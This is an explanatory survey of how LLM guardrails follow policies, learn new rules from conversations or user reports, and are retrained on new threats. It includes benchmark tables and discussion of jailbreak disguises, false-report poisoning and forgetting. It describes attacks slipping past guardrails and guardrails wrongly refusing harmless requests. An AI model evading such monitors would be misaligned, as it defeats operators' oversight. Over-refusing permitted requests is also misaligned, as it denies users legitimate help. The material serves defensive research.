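Real policies contain exceptions and conditions, which models handle far worse than single rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. At level 0, the model can judge each rule separately. Level 1 adds exceptions that cancel a rule, like the homework service's exception for health, and conditions that make a rule stricter. Level 2 rewrites the policy in invented terms that the model has to learn from the policy itself.

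Policies average about 16 rules at level 0, 29 at level 1 and 33 at level 2. To score a point, the model must name exactly the rules the conversation violates, typically five to seven.

| Model, given the whole policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

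The scoring makes the models look worse than they would in many applications. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right in only about 52% of cases. A guardrail that only has to block or allow a message can still make the right decision when it misses one of several violations, but an auditor who relies on the cited clauses can tolerate fewer errors.

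At level 0, models often react to a keyword without checking who said it or whether the sentence denies it, so GPT-5.5 may treat a claim that the chatbot only reports as one it endorses. At level 1, a common mistake is to apply an exception because one phrase seems to fit, even though the rest of the conversation rules it out. In the school example, a child could mention health in passing and get an answer that the policy should still block.

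Zhang and colleagues found that some models do better when they judge one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and conditions already gathered beside it. This raised the level 1 score of gpt-oss-safeguard-120B from 2.0% to 42.3%, which suggests that its main difficulty is keeping track of the whole policy. However, somebody has to organise the policy this way, and the guardrail has to run about 29 checks per conversation instead of one. Even with this help, DynaGuard-8B scored only 6.5% at level 0 and almost nothing at higher levels.

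More reasoning also helps GPT-5.5 at the two harder levels, though hardly at level 0. Models released since June 2026 may do better. Zhang and colleagues did not test people on the same task, so it is unclear how high a score to expect. Language models wrote the policies and voted on the correct answers. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of those answers, but some of the apparent mistakes may still be errors in the benchmark. Level 2 is probably a harder test than most operators need, since few companies write policies in an invented vocabulary. The level 1 results are a more realistic warning, because almost any company policy has exceptions.

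### Knowing what to write

Even a guardrail that applied every rule perfectly would depend on someone having written the right ones. Bai and colleagues designed SingGuard to judge only by the active policy, so it may label a risk safe if no rule covers it. This suits a hospital that wants to permit anatomical terms, but it also lets through any harm that the operator failed to foresee. Air Canada could have written a rule to block any statement about refunds that differed from its official terms, but to do so before the passenger's case, it would have had to anticipate that its chatbot might get them wrong.

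OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) acknowledges that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, because the work requires knowledge of both the subject and AI. OpenAI published ready-made policies on six subjects, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, and advised developers to adapt them to their own products. A toll company would still have to write its own rules on hardship and family violence.

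OpenAI's user guide suggests running a draft policy through the model before launch to find vague definitions and borderline cases. A test on past conversations can reveal only problems that appeared in them. A person still has to write any missing rule, unless the system can draft one from its own failures.

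## The case for learning rules from conversations without retraining

Some researchers propose having the guardrail draft its own missing rules. The model stays fixed, and the system stores what it learns as text, which it gives to the model with later messages. Suppose a toll company's guardrail rejects a driver's message that she has forgotten her password, and she complains. Overnight, an LLM turns the complaint into a rule: "Allow customers to ask for help with their own forgotten passwords." From the next morning, the system gives the guardrail that rule whenever a similar message arrives.

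Staff can read the new rule and delete it if it causes trouble. If the company retrained the model on the same complaint, the lesson would be spread across parameters that nobody can read. One complaint may also be enough to suggest a rule, but it is very little to train on.

The system first has to detect its mistakes. Lattice, published in January 2026, does this by comparing its rules with a general safety check, while LiSA, published in May 2026, relies on user reports.

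### Building rules from 100 conversations

Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, present a system from the company Distyl AI that writes its first rules from 100 labelled conversations. They took these from ProsocialDialog, a public collection of 58,000 conversations with safety labels, and kept only those that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Each rule is a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It lists what to look for and asks for a verdict with a reason. The same model writes and revises the rules, in a loop:

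1. For each labelled conversation, the model invents a user and plays out a similar dialogue of three turns.
2. Every rule checks the new dialogue. If any rule fires, the dialogue counts as flagged, and the system compares this result with the original label.
3. The system calculates F1 over all 100 conversations. If the score is lower than the best so far, it restores the best set of rules.
4. Otherwise it edits the rules. It broadens a rule that should have caught a missed case, or writes a new one if no existing rule is close. It narrows rules that raised false alarms, deletes rules that never fired and merges similar ones.

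The invented dialogue keeps the label of the original, even if the simulated user is more harmful or less harmful than the real one. Some edits may therefore correct mistakes that the rules didn't make.

Lattice began with 23 rules and an F1 of 82%. Its best version, after seven rounds, had 6 rules and an F1 of 93%. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 17 to about 5 on the 50 harmless conversations. Precision rose from 73% to 91%, while recall rose only from 94% to 96%. Merging the rules also makes the guardrail cheaper to run, because each rule is a separate prompt. The whole process took 46 minutes and cost about $20, not counting running the rules afterwards.

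Broadhurst and colleagues then tested the six rules on 652 other conversations from the same part of the collection, half of them harmful:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword list | 95% | 32% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98% | 50% | 66% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 93% | 87% |
| Lattice | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Lattice and NeMo Guardrails caught the same share of harmful conversations, so Lattice's four-point lead comes entirely from raising about half as many false alarms. It still flagged about one harmless conversation in ten.

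The comparison favours Lattice because it had learned from 100 examples with the same kind of labels as the test, while the other systems had seen none. ProsocialDialog also covers rude jokes and bad advice, which Meta did not design Llama Guard to catch. A closer comparison would have given GPT-4o-mini a short policy written by a person who had read the same 100 conversations. Without this, it is unclear how much the automatic editing adds. The test also contained no sophisticated jailbreaks, which Broadhurst and colleagues leave to future work.

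The published rules show why readability is useful. One rule covers illegal, unsafe and unethical behaviour in general, but it also forbids help with unauthorised activities in "correctional facilities". That clause probably comes from one or two training conversations, and a toll company could delete it in seconds. Anyone reading the rule can also see that its description mentions exceptions for educational and hypothetical discussions but its text contains none.

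### Finding gaps after launch

Once Lattice is in service, conversations arrive without labels, so it checks each one both with its own rules and with a general-purpose safety prompt. If the general check flags a conversation and none of the rules do, Lattice records a possible gap in its rules.

For each gap, one model generates variants of the conversation that pursue the same harmful goal, and another model answers them under the current rules. Lattice sorts the results into attacks that got through, attacks it blocked and harmless conversations it wrongly flagged. It then broadens, narrows, adds or merges rules as before. If F1 falls after the edits, Lattice restores the old rules.

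Broadhurst and colleagues tested Lattice on 100 conversations about ethics, after building the rules on conversations about social behaviour. Lattice found 8 gaps, generated 24 test cases and made 5 edits. F1 rose from 86% to 93%.

This is thin evidence. If about half of the 100 conversations were harmful, seven points correspond to roughly seven fewer mistakes. The paper's text mentions a held-out set for checking edits, but its published algorithm calculates F1 on the same 100 conversations it searched for gaps. The result therefore shows that Lattice can repair gaps it has already found, but not whether the repairs help with new conversations. Calculating F1 also requires correct labels, which live conversations don't have, so a company would still need people to label a sample before Lattice could determine when to restore its old rules.

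A more basic limit is that Lattice can't learn from a threat that both its rules and the general check miss. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in support of retraining in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Suppose customers receive 100 messages that help with a new kind of fraud, and Lattice's rules catch none of them. If the general check flags 50, Lattice can learn from those but treats the other 50 as harmless. If the general check flags none, Lattice can't start learning to detect the fraud.

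The general check is also unreliable on an organisation's own rules. It has no basis for flagging a wrong toll fee or an unauthorised refund. It may also flag content the organisation deliberately allows, such as anatomical terms on a hospital's website, and Lattice could then write a rule against that content.

### Learning from reported mistakes

People who use a service can report mistakes that a general check would miss. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google and Seoul National University, learns from such reports. It starts with a fixed guardrail model that answers "allow" or "refuse". It collects reported mistakes during the day, each with the correct answer, and rebuilds its rules at the end of the day.

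A stronger model first turns the day's reports into at most three *broad rules*. One rule from the experiments allows people in confidential roles to share general or public information, such as an event's schedule, as long as they disclose no protected data. When two rules mean nearly the same thing, LiSA merges them and adds up their evidence.

Similar cases sometimes need different answers, which broad rules can miss. LiSA also groups past cases by similarity and looks for groups that contain both "allow" and "refuse" decisions. In one such group, someone tells another person that Ben attended a public lecture. Sharing this was usually appropriate if the lecture was about dialogue between faiths, but not if it was held by a fringe group with radical beliefs. For each mixed group, LiSA writes a pair of *local rules*, one for each answer, that list the differences between the two sides.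 A toll company might need such a pair for questions about past trips, which could come from a driver disputing a charge or from someone tracking another person's movements.

When a new message arrives, LiSA retrieves up to two local rules and two broad rules on similar subjects, along with a few similar cases. The model has to decide whether each one applies before it gives its verdict. If LiSA finds no relevant rule, the original guardrail decides alone. The rules therefore serve as advice, so an auditor can read them but can't be certain that the model will follow them.

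### How much evidence a rule needs

A bad broad rule can affect many later messages, so LiSA withholds each one until there is enough evidence for it. Let s be the number of cases in which the rule's answer agreed with the reported correct answer, and c the number in which it disagreed. LiSA begins by treating every possible accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and c contradictions, its estimate of the rule's true accuracy follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion. The rule's confidence score is a low point on that curve:

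Conf = Q_δ(Beta(1 + s, 1 + c))

Q_δ is the lower quantile, the value that the true accuracy has only a probability δ of falling below. If a rule has no contradictions, the probability that its accuracy is below x is x^(s+1). Setting this equal to δ gives a simpler formula:

Conf = δ^(1/(s+1))

At the 10% quantile, a rule with one success and no failures scores 0.1^(1/2), or about 0.32, and a rule with ten successes and no failures scores 0.1^(1/11), or about 0.81. The first rule scores lower because one success could easily be luck.

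Kim and colleagues use the stricter 5% quantile and show the model a broad rule only if its score is at least 0.55:

| Successes | Contradictions | Plain accuracy | Score at 10% | Score at 5% | Used by LiSA? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.32 | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.63 | 0.57 | Yes |

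A rule passes with seven successes and one contradiction but narrowly fails with four successes and no contradictions. LiSA does not apply this test to local rules, because it creates them only where the evidence conflicts and the test would remove many of them.

The mathematical guarantee is weak. Kim and colleagues prove that a rule that passes has an expected error rate of at most (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%, which is no better than random guessing. Most rules should do much better. For example, after five successes and no contradictions, the expected accuracy is 6/7, or about 86%.

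The counts also make new rules look better than they are. A new rule starts with a success for every report in its batch whose correct answer matches the rule's, including reports on other subjects. If a day's five reports all concern messages that the guardrail wrongly refused, a rule to allow something starts with five successes and passes before LiSA has tried it on any new case. A stricter design would count only cases that arrived after the rule was written, but it would learn more slowly.

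### LiSA's simulated deployment

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ cover whether it is appropriate to share a piece of information in a given situation, and include deliberately ambiguous cases. AgentHarm contains harmful and harmless tasks for AI agents. The researchers simulated ten days with 50 cases a day for each privacy set, and five days with 60 cases a day for AgentHarm. At the end of each day, every method received the cases it had got wrong, with the correct answers. The researchers then tested each method on separate cases, 500 for each privacy set and 116 for AgentHarm.

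They compared LiSA with three systems that also learn without retraining:

- *AGrail* keeps a safety checklist for each kind of action. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AGrail*, use two copies of an LLM, one to revise the checklist and the other to carry out the checks and delete those that are redundant or block legitimate work.
- *Synapse* doesn't write rules. *Synapse* (2023) stores past cases and retrieves the most similar ones as examples for the model, a method designed for agents that control a computer.
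- *ReasoningBank* turns experience into short pieces of general advice. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built it for web browsing and programming, where it learns from an agent's successes as well as its failures.

The table gives the results on the last day, averaged over the three sets, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail model. The scores are *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "refuse" and "allow". To simulate unreliable users, the researchers also reversed the answers in a random 10% or 20% of the reports.

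| Method | All reports correct | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

ReasoningBank did better than Synapse when every report was correct, but slightly worse when a fifth were wrong. ReasoningBank turns reports into general advice, which spreads errors as well as lessons, so one false report can affect many later cases. In Synapse, a false report remains a single bad example that affects only similar cases. LiSA kept more of its advantage, and with a fifth of the reports reversed it still did much better than the guardrail that had learned nothing.

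The version of ReasoningBank in this test had only failures to learn from, because the simulation reported nothing else. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original system, which raised one web-browsing agent's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%. The result is more useful as a test of broad rules without LiSA's other two features.

Kim and colleagues also removed those features from LiSA one at a time. When all reports were correct, removing the local rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the confidence test lowered it only to 0.959. With a fifth of the reports reversed, the confidence test mattered much more:

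| How LiSA decides which broad rules to use | Score with 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---:|
| Uses every relevant rule | 0.854 |
| Uses plain accuracy, successes ÷ total | 0.883 |
| Uses the lower quantile of the Beta distribution | 0.917 |

Local rules thus help with hard distinctions, and the confidence test protects against bad reports. The quality of the model that writes the rules also matters. When the researchers replaced it with the small model used as the guardrail, the score fell to 0.915, a larger drop than removing the local rules caused. A company can probably afford a strong model for this job because it runs only when someone reports a mistake.

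### What the simulation cannot show

The simulation reported every mistake to LiSA, but real users report some kinds far more often than others. A driver whose question the guardrail refuses has a reason to complain, while someone who deliberately obtains a harmful answer does not. Real reports would probably include many wrongful refusals and few wrongful permissions, so the rules could gradually become too permissive. The experiments can't show this effect because the simulation reported both kinds of mistake equally.

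The false reports were also random and independent. In practice, hundreds of customers may misunderstand the same refund policy and report the same correct answer as a mistake. The confidence test would count each report as separate evidence, and the false rule would pass. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, related to one another or wrong in systematic ways. Attackers could also submit false reports deliberately, which random reversals don't simulate.

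The ten-day experiment was too short to show what happens when an organisation changes its policy. By the end, the rule about sharing public information had 170 successes and 2 contradictions. Under the formula, it would stay in use until it had more than 100 contradictions. If the policy changed suddenly, the guardrail could keep applying the outdated rule for a long time unless someone deleted it.

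LiSA keeps the original drafts behind its merged rules and rebuilds the rule set from them after each day's reports. If an operator deletes only the merged rule, it may return after the next rebuild, so a practical version would need a way to block a rule permanently.

### New rules that break old decisions

A rule that fixes one mistake can cause others. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues measured this in *VEPA* (October 2026), which shares four authors with *LiSA*. They ran a mixture of three agent safety tests in ten rounds and revealed the correct answers to half of the cases after each round. Among cases that all the methods had originally judged correctly, LiSA's updates caused errors on 8.5% and AGrail's on 7.5%.

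In this study, LiSA reached an F1 of 0.80 and AGrail 0.78, a much smaller difference than in LiSA's own experiments. With 10% of the answers reversed, LiSA fell to 0.76, just below AGrail's 0.77. The F1 comparison covered only cases that VEPA's own rules could decide, which may have put the other systems at a disadvantage. Still, the results give reason to doubt that LiSA's resistance to bad reports carries over to other data.

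The order in which cases arrive can also affect what a system learns. Luo and colleagues tested AGrail with the cases shuffled into different orders. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its accuracy hardly changed, averaging 99.1% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 72.8% with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. Two companies using the same weak model could therefore end up with guardrails of quite different quality because they received the same reports in a different order.

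Nguyen and colleagues argue that rules in ordinary language are hard to check for conflicts. "Help customers with forgotten passwords" and "Refuse requests for login details" may or may not contradict each other, depending on how the model interprets them. In VEPA, an LLM still proposes the rules, but it must write them in a restricted language with fixed fields. A rule might say to refuse if the data are confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation. An ordinary program can then check whether two rules with opposite answers could apply to the same case, and reject the new rule if they could.

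VEPA also tests each proposed change on past cases. It activates a rule only when the evidence suggests an error rate below 5%, which takes at least 13 successes with no contradictions. VEPA reached an F1 of 0.86 in the mixed test, and its updates reversed only 3.8% of previously correct decisions. In a separate test that counted undecided cases as errors, removing the check for conflicts and invalid rules lowered F1 by 0.13.

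These guarantees apply only after an LLM has translated the case into the fixed fields, and the LLM can make mistakes. VEPA also can't learn a rule about anything its fields don't describe. By the last round, it could decide 80% to 89% of the cases in each of the three tests, and another guardrail had to handle the rest. The method suits agents, whose actions have obvious fields such as a tool and a recipient. It would probably cover less of an open conversation, where a customer may hint at financial hardship without stating it.

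### Learning what to allow

A guardrail that learns mainly from attacks may start refusing harmless messages that resemble them. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by including in each stored rule both a condition for blocking a request and a description of similar requests that the guardrail should allow. People can read and delete each rule separately, as with Lattice and LiSA.

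In tests on agents with six types of jailbreak, Membrane refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, compared with 27% to 32% for AGrail. When Choi and colleagues removed the paired conditions, the average refusal rate for harmless tasks rose from 6.3% to 20.5%. The safe side of each rule therefore seems to prevent many of these mistaken refusals.

Another experiment tested how Membrane responds to a new type of attack. Membrane first learned from five types, then received a stream of requests that included the sixth, judging each request before learning from it. F1 rose clearly in 11 of 12 such streams. In the hardest one, which used persuasive language against an agent, the share of attacks that got through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. These refusals rose at least slightly in 11 of the 12 streams, so learning from attacks still made the guardrail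 more restrictive, even with the paired rules.

In the experiment, Membrane received a harmless counterpart for every attack. A live service would have to generate these counterparts itself, and poor ones could make the guardrail too permissive or too strict.

The number of learned rules doesn't have to keep growing. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that writes rules after an agent causes an incident. Over three rounds, the number of rules grew only in the second and stayed the same in the third. However, the agents repeated the same tasks in each round, so the experiment didn't show how the number would change as new threats arrived.

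Ming and colleagues object that an attack in a truly new form will match none of the stored rules. Membrane's results suggest that a system can often write a suitable rule after seeing a few examples, but in the hardest stream about a third of the attacks still got through. Part of the difficulty may be that the model is fixed. A rule can specify which requests to refuse, but making it clearer won't help if the model can't recognise such a request in disguise.

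## The case for retraining on each confirmed threat

When a guardrail can't recognise a new threat even with a clear rule, advocates of retraining would change the model itself. Companies have usually retrained by hand, which can take days or weeks for each threat, but much of the work can now run automatically.

Between April and June 2026, the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies trained its guardrail, which screens traffic for businesses such as banks, on six new threats in turn. The last was a disguise that uses mathematical notation. Ming and colleagues report that the guardrail's F1 on this disguise rose only from 58% to 69% while it learned the other five threats, then reached 97% once it trained on the disguise itself.

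A guardrail that never changes can also become less effective gradually. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and ordinary requests, then ran it unchanged on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They also tested a version retrained every week on its own labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Retraining weekly on human labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own.

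The data are from 2023, and Piet and colleagues partly simulated how often people used each jailbreak, based on votes on a website that collected jailbreaks. They acknowledge that a detector can label its own training data only while attacks change slowly, because it treats any attack it misses as harmless, as Lattice does. Sangfor therefore has people confirm each new threat.

### One round of retraining

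Sangfor's system is called SESG, short for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails. The guardrail is a small model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels a request, or a request and its reply, as harmful or harmless. SESG handles familiar harms in an unfamiliar disguise, and also harms in plain language that the guardrail never learned. Help with gambling was one of the latter. A round works like this:

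1. *A person confirms the threat.* Sangfor's security team collects at least 30 examples and writes down where the boundary lies. Text that coaches or encourages gambling is harmful, while research on gambling and warnings against it are harmless. Leads come from customers, internal tests and published research, and from an automatic search for clusters of unfamiliar messages.
2. *A generator writes training examples.* Three LLMs produce about 4,000, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new harm, they write variations on the team's examples. For a new disguise, they apply it to requests that already have labels, and each result keeps its label.
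3. *A validator checks and rebalances them.* It compares each label with the team's description and returns faulty examples to the generator. It then runs the deployed guardrail eight times on each remaining example. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The validator keeps every hard example but only some of the easy ones.
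4. *A router tests the retrained guardrail and chooses what to do next.*

The router applies fixed thresholds:

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90% on the new threat | Return to the generator |
| F1 of at least 95% on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Deploy |
| Anything else | Repair the model, then test again |

Repair uses reinforcement learning. The guardrail answers each training example eight times and receives a reward for correct answers, with a larger penalty for missing harm than for a false alarm. If a round fails twice, a person takes over.

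The 5-point limit is measured only against the previous version. A guardrail could lose four points on an old threat in every round and still pass each time, so a cautious operator would also compare each new score with the best earlier one.

### Harmless examples that look harmful

If the generator had paired the gambling examples with harmless questions about the weather, the guardrail could have labelled every example correctly by treating words such as "bet" and "odds" as signs of harm. Once deployed, it would then have blocked a bank customer who asked how to stop gambling.

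Sangfor's generator therefore writes harmless examples on the same subject as the harmful ones. It might pair a request for a betting system with a question about why betting systems lose money. The paired texts can be very similar. In a pair from another round, both give advice about a gas leak. The harmful one recommends switching on an extractor fan, which can ignite the gas, and the harmless one recommends opening the windows and leaving.

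On Sangfor's gambling test, the original guardrail caught 43% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. After the gambling round of retraining, the guardrail caught 353 of 357 harmful messages (99%) and wrongly flagged 6 of 399 harmless ones (1.5%).

Ming and colleagues did not measure how much of this improvement came from the near-identical harmless examples. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of harmless training prompts on another guardrail. When trained on disguised versions of both harmful and harmless prompts, that guardrail allowed 80% of a set of harmless requests that guardrails tend to refuse. It allowed 59% when the harmless prompts were left undisguised in training, and 25% when they were removed.

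### Which examples to keep

The guardrail tends to make one kind of mistake on a new threat. It let most gambling messages through, but it flagged 67% of the harmless messages in the role-play test, where attackers ask the model to adopt a persona. The validator corrects for this when it chooses easy examples. For each label, it keeps

min(ρ × H, E)

easy examples, where H and E are the numbers of hard and easy examples with that label. The rate ρ is 0.5 for the label the guardrail already handles better and 0.25 for the other.

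In the role-play round, the published totals imply about 1,104 hard harmless examples and 570 hard harmful ones. The validator would have added about 276 easy harmless examples (0.25 × 1,104) and 285 easy harmful ones (0.5 × 570), bringing the total to 2,235.

Ming and colleagues compared this mixture with three alternatives:

| Examples kept | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: number | Role-play: F1 |
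|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 4,000 | 97.3% | 4,000 | 98.5% |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 90.1% | 1,674 | 93.6% |
| Hard, plus easy at SESG's rates | 2,740 | 98.6% | 2,235 | 98.4% |
| Hard, plus easy at reversed rates | 2,980 | 94.0% | 2,368 | 97.3% |

The paper reports an F1 of 89.4% for training on hard examples alone in the role-play round, but that figure repeats the recall. The paper's recall, false positive rate and test-set counts give an F1 of about 93.6%, so dropping the easy examples lowered F1 less in that round than the paper states.

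SESG's mixture performs about as well as the full batch with roughly a third to a half fewer new examples, so its main benefit is that it reduces the training needed. The easy examples still matter because a guardrail trained only on its mistakes can overcorrect. In the gambling round, training on hard examples alone produced a false positive rate of 8.8%, compared with 1.5% for SESG's mixture.

Two of the six rounds needed repair, which raised F1 from 92.7% to 96.7% on requests disguised in classical Chinese and from 93.5% to 98.4% on role-play. The role-play repair also improved the scores on all four earlier threats, but F1 fell from 73.2% to 68.7% on mathematical disguises, which the guardrail had not yet been trained on.

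### Sangfor's record from April to June 2026

An SESG round without repair takes about 16 hours. The security team spends about 2 hours confirming the threat, the generator runs for 5 hours and the validator for 3, and training takes 6 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Repair brings the total to about 24 hours. Sangfor's team needs 40 to 90 hours per threat when working by hand. Neither figure includes the time before anyone notices the threat, and the SESG breakdown also leaves out the review before release.

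Fifteen threats needed a response during this period, and SESG closed 14 of them, or about seven a month. The security team had managed three or four a month by hand. Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six:

| Threat | Harmful / harmless test cases | F1 at the start | F1 after its own round | F1 after all six rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classical Chinese disguise | 1,039 / 898 | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
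| False claims about territory | 2,034 / 1,795 | 21.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 / 56 | 61.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 357 / 399 | 52.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play disguise | 1,260 / 643 | 84.1% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Mathematical disguise | 413 / 497 | 58.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The row on territory reflects the content rules of the place where Sangfor's guardrail runs, and an operator elsewhere would need to confirm different threats. The method seems to transfer to other models. When the researchers repeated all six rounds on three other models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each model's F1 on gambling rose from between 43% and 48% to at least 98%.

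Sangfor staff and their university co-authors ran these tests on Sangfor's own traffic. They built the test sets largely from messages the deployed guardrail had misjudged, so the starting scores are probably worse than they would be on ordinary traffic. The final scores may look slightly too good, because the router appears to use the same tests. If a version scores badly, SESG repairs or rebuilds it until it passes or a person takes over.

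The test sets exclude the examples that started each round, but they could still contain close variants of those examples. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that mainly edits a readable list of intents instead of retraining, but separates its data more strictly. It keeps all variants from one attack campaign together, so no campaign appears in both the data used to suggest a change and the data used to test it.

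The researchers also tested Sangfor's guardrail on three published attacks that were not in its training data, with about 500 examples of each. They took one set from the original study and recreated the other two. They report F1 scores of 92% to 97%, but the sets contain no harmless messages, so precision is automatically 100%. Those scores correspond to recall of only about 86% to 94%. Sangfor has released all nine test sets, so other researchers can check the results.

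### The threat that SESG could not close

The fifteenth threat was an attack in a low-resource language, one with relatively little text for training models. SESG failed twice and passed the attack to the security team. Ming and colleagues explain that the LLMs in the generator are weak in such languages, so they write poor training examples.

Other guardrails may have inherited a similar weakness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that recent guardrails cover up to 119 languages but rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. *SingGuard* says that guardrails often fail to flag unsafe requests in languages other than English.

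Some models are more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found this in 22 of the 61 chat model configurations it tested across ten languages. It tested the models themselves and not separate guardrails, but the result suggests that a company should test each language it serves instead of assuming that protection is weaker in low-resource ones. The company may also need fluent speakers on call, since automatic retraining is least reliable in languages the generator writes poorly.

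SESG also learns only from single requests or single exchanges, because nearly all of Sangfor's traffic takes this form. It can't learn to recognize a threat that becomes visible only over several messages, such as a series of innocent-looking questions that together reveal someone's travel history. Ming and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. They keep human confirmation partly because it makes the system harder to poison.

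### How retraining can erase old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new data. A model stores all its skills in the same parameters, so an update that teaches it about gambling can damage its ability to recognise hate speech.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They trained Granite Guardian, an IBM guardrail, on 2,000 harmless examples of general instructions and answers. It refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before the training and none afterwards.

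The new outputs were incoherent, neither refusing nor giving harmful help. The model may have lost the format of its verdicts as well as its ability to recognise harm. Sangfor's training examples include the verdicts that its guardrail has to produce, so that guardrail is less likely to collapse in the same way. The experiment still shows that harmless training data can disable a guardrail, so operators need to retest old skills after every update.

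*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three broad remedies: replaying old examples, penalising changes to important parameters, and adding capacity for new tasks.

Hossain and colleagues use a penalty. They identify the directions in the model's internal activity that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, and add a cost to training whenever an update shifts activity along them. The total cost is

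L = L_task + λ × L_safety

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and grows when the new task conflicts with the old skill. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 harmful prompts after the same training. This is a large recovery, but with so few prompts the true refusal rate remains uncertain.

Each round of SESG starts again from the original base model and trains on all the examples from past rounds along with the new ones. Sangfor can therefore discard a bad version without it affecting the next. After six rounds, no threat's score was more than 0.6 points below its level just after the round that added it. F1 rose on five of six general safety benchmarks and fell by about 0.2 points on the other.

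Full replay takes more compute as threats accumulate, but the increase is slow. SESG keeps between 2,000 and 2,800 new examples per threat, so 14 threats would add roughly 28,000 to 39,000 examples to the original training set of 200,000. A company that can't store its old examples, for instance because they contain customer data, could not use this method.

Replaying a small sample of old training data may be enough to limit forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a series of general tasks. Without replay, its performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points. The paper's method, which replays the model's own answers to old questions, reduced the loss to 2.3 points with 1% of the old data and to 0.7 points with 10%. The tasks did not include guardrail work, so a company would have to check whether such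 a small sample also preserves a guardrail's ability to detect rare harms.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on fixed answers, because the model learns from its own outputs. *RL's Razor* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. This may help explain why SESG's repair step did not damage earlier skills, but the repair also reused all the old examples, so the two effects are hard to separate.

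### One specialist for each kind of threat

Another remedy is to add a new model without changing the old ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteGuard, in which a router sends each conversation to one or more of five small specialist models. These cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Each specialist lists any violations in its own field, and RouteGuard combines the lists. If the router detects no danger, it labels the conversation safe without sending it to a specialist.

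To test RouteGuard, the researchers assembled 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets and relabelled them under 15 categories of harm. Three LLMs agreed on 20,133 of the labels, and human annotators settled the rest. The "familiar" columns below use the same sources as the training data, and the "new" columns use two sources held back from training. Category F1 measures how well a guardrail identifies the right kinds of harm.

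| Guardrail | Safe/unsafe accuracy, familiar | Category F1, familiar | Safe/unsafe accuracy, new | Category F1, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.2% | 72.2% | 87.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, retrained | 89.0% | 71.8% | 81.5% | 23.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, retrained | 88.2% | 70.4% | 84.8% | 46.4% |

Specialists made almost no difference on familiar sources. On new sources, RouteGuard was clearly better at identifying the type of harm, which would help a company that sends fraud and self-harm cases to different teams. For a company that only needs to allow or block messages, the gain over Llama Guard is about two percentage points.

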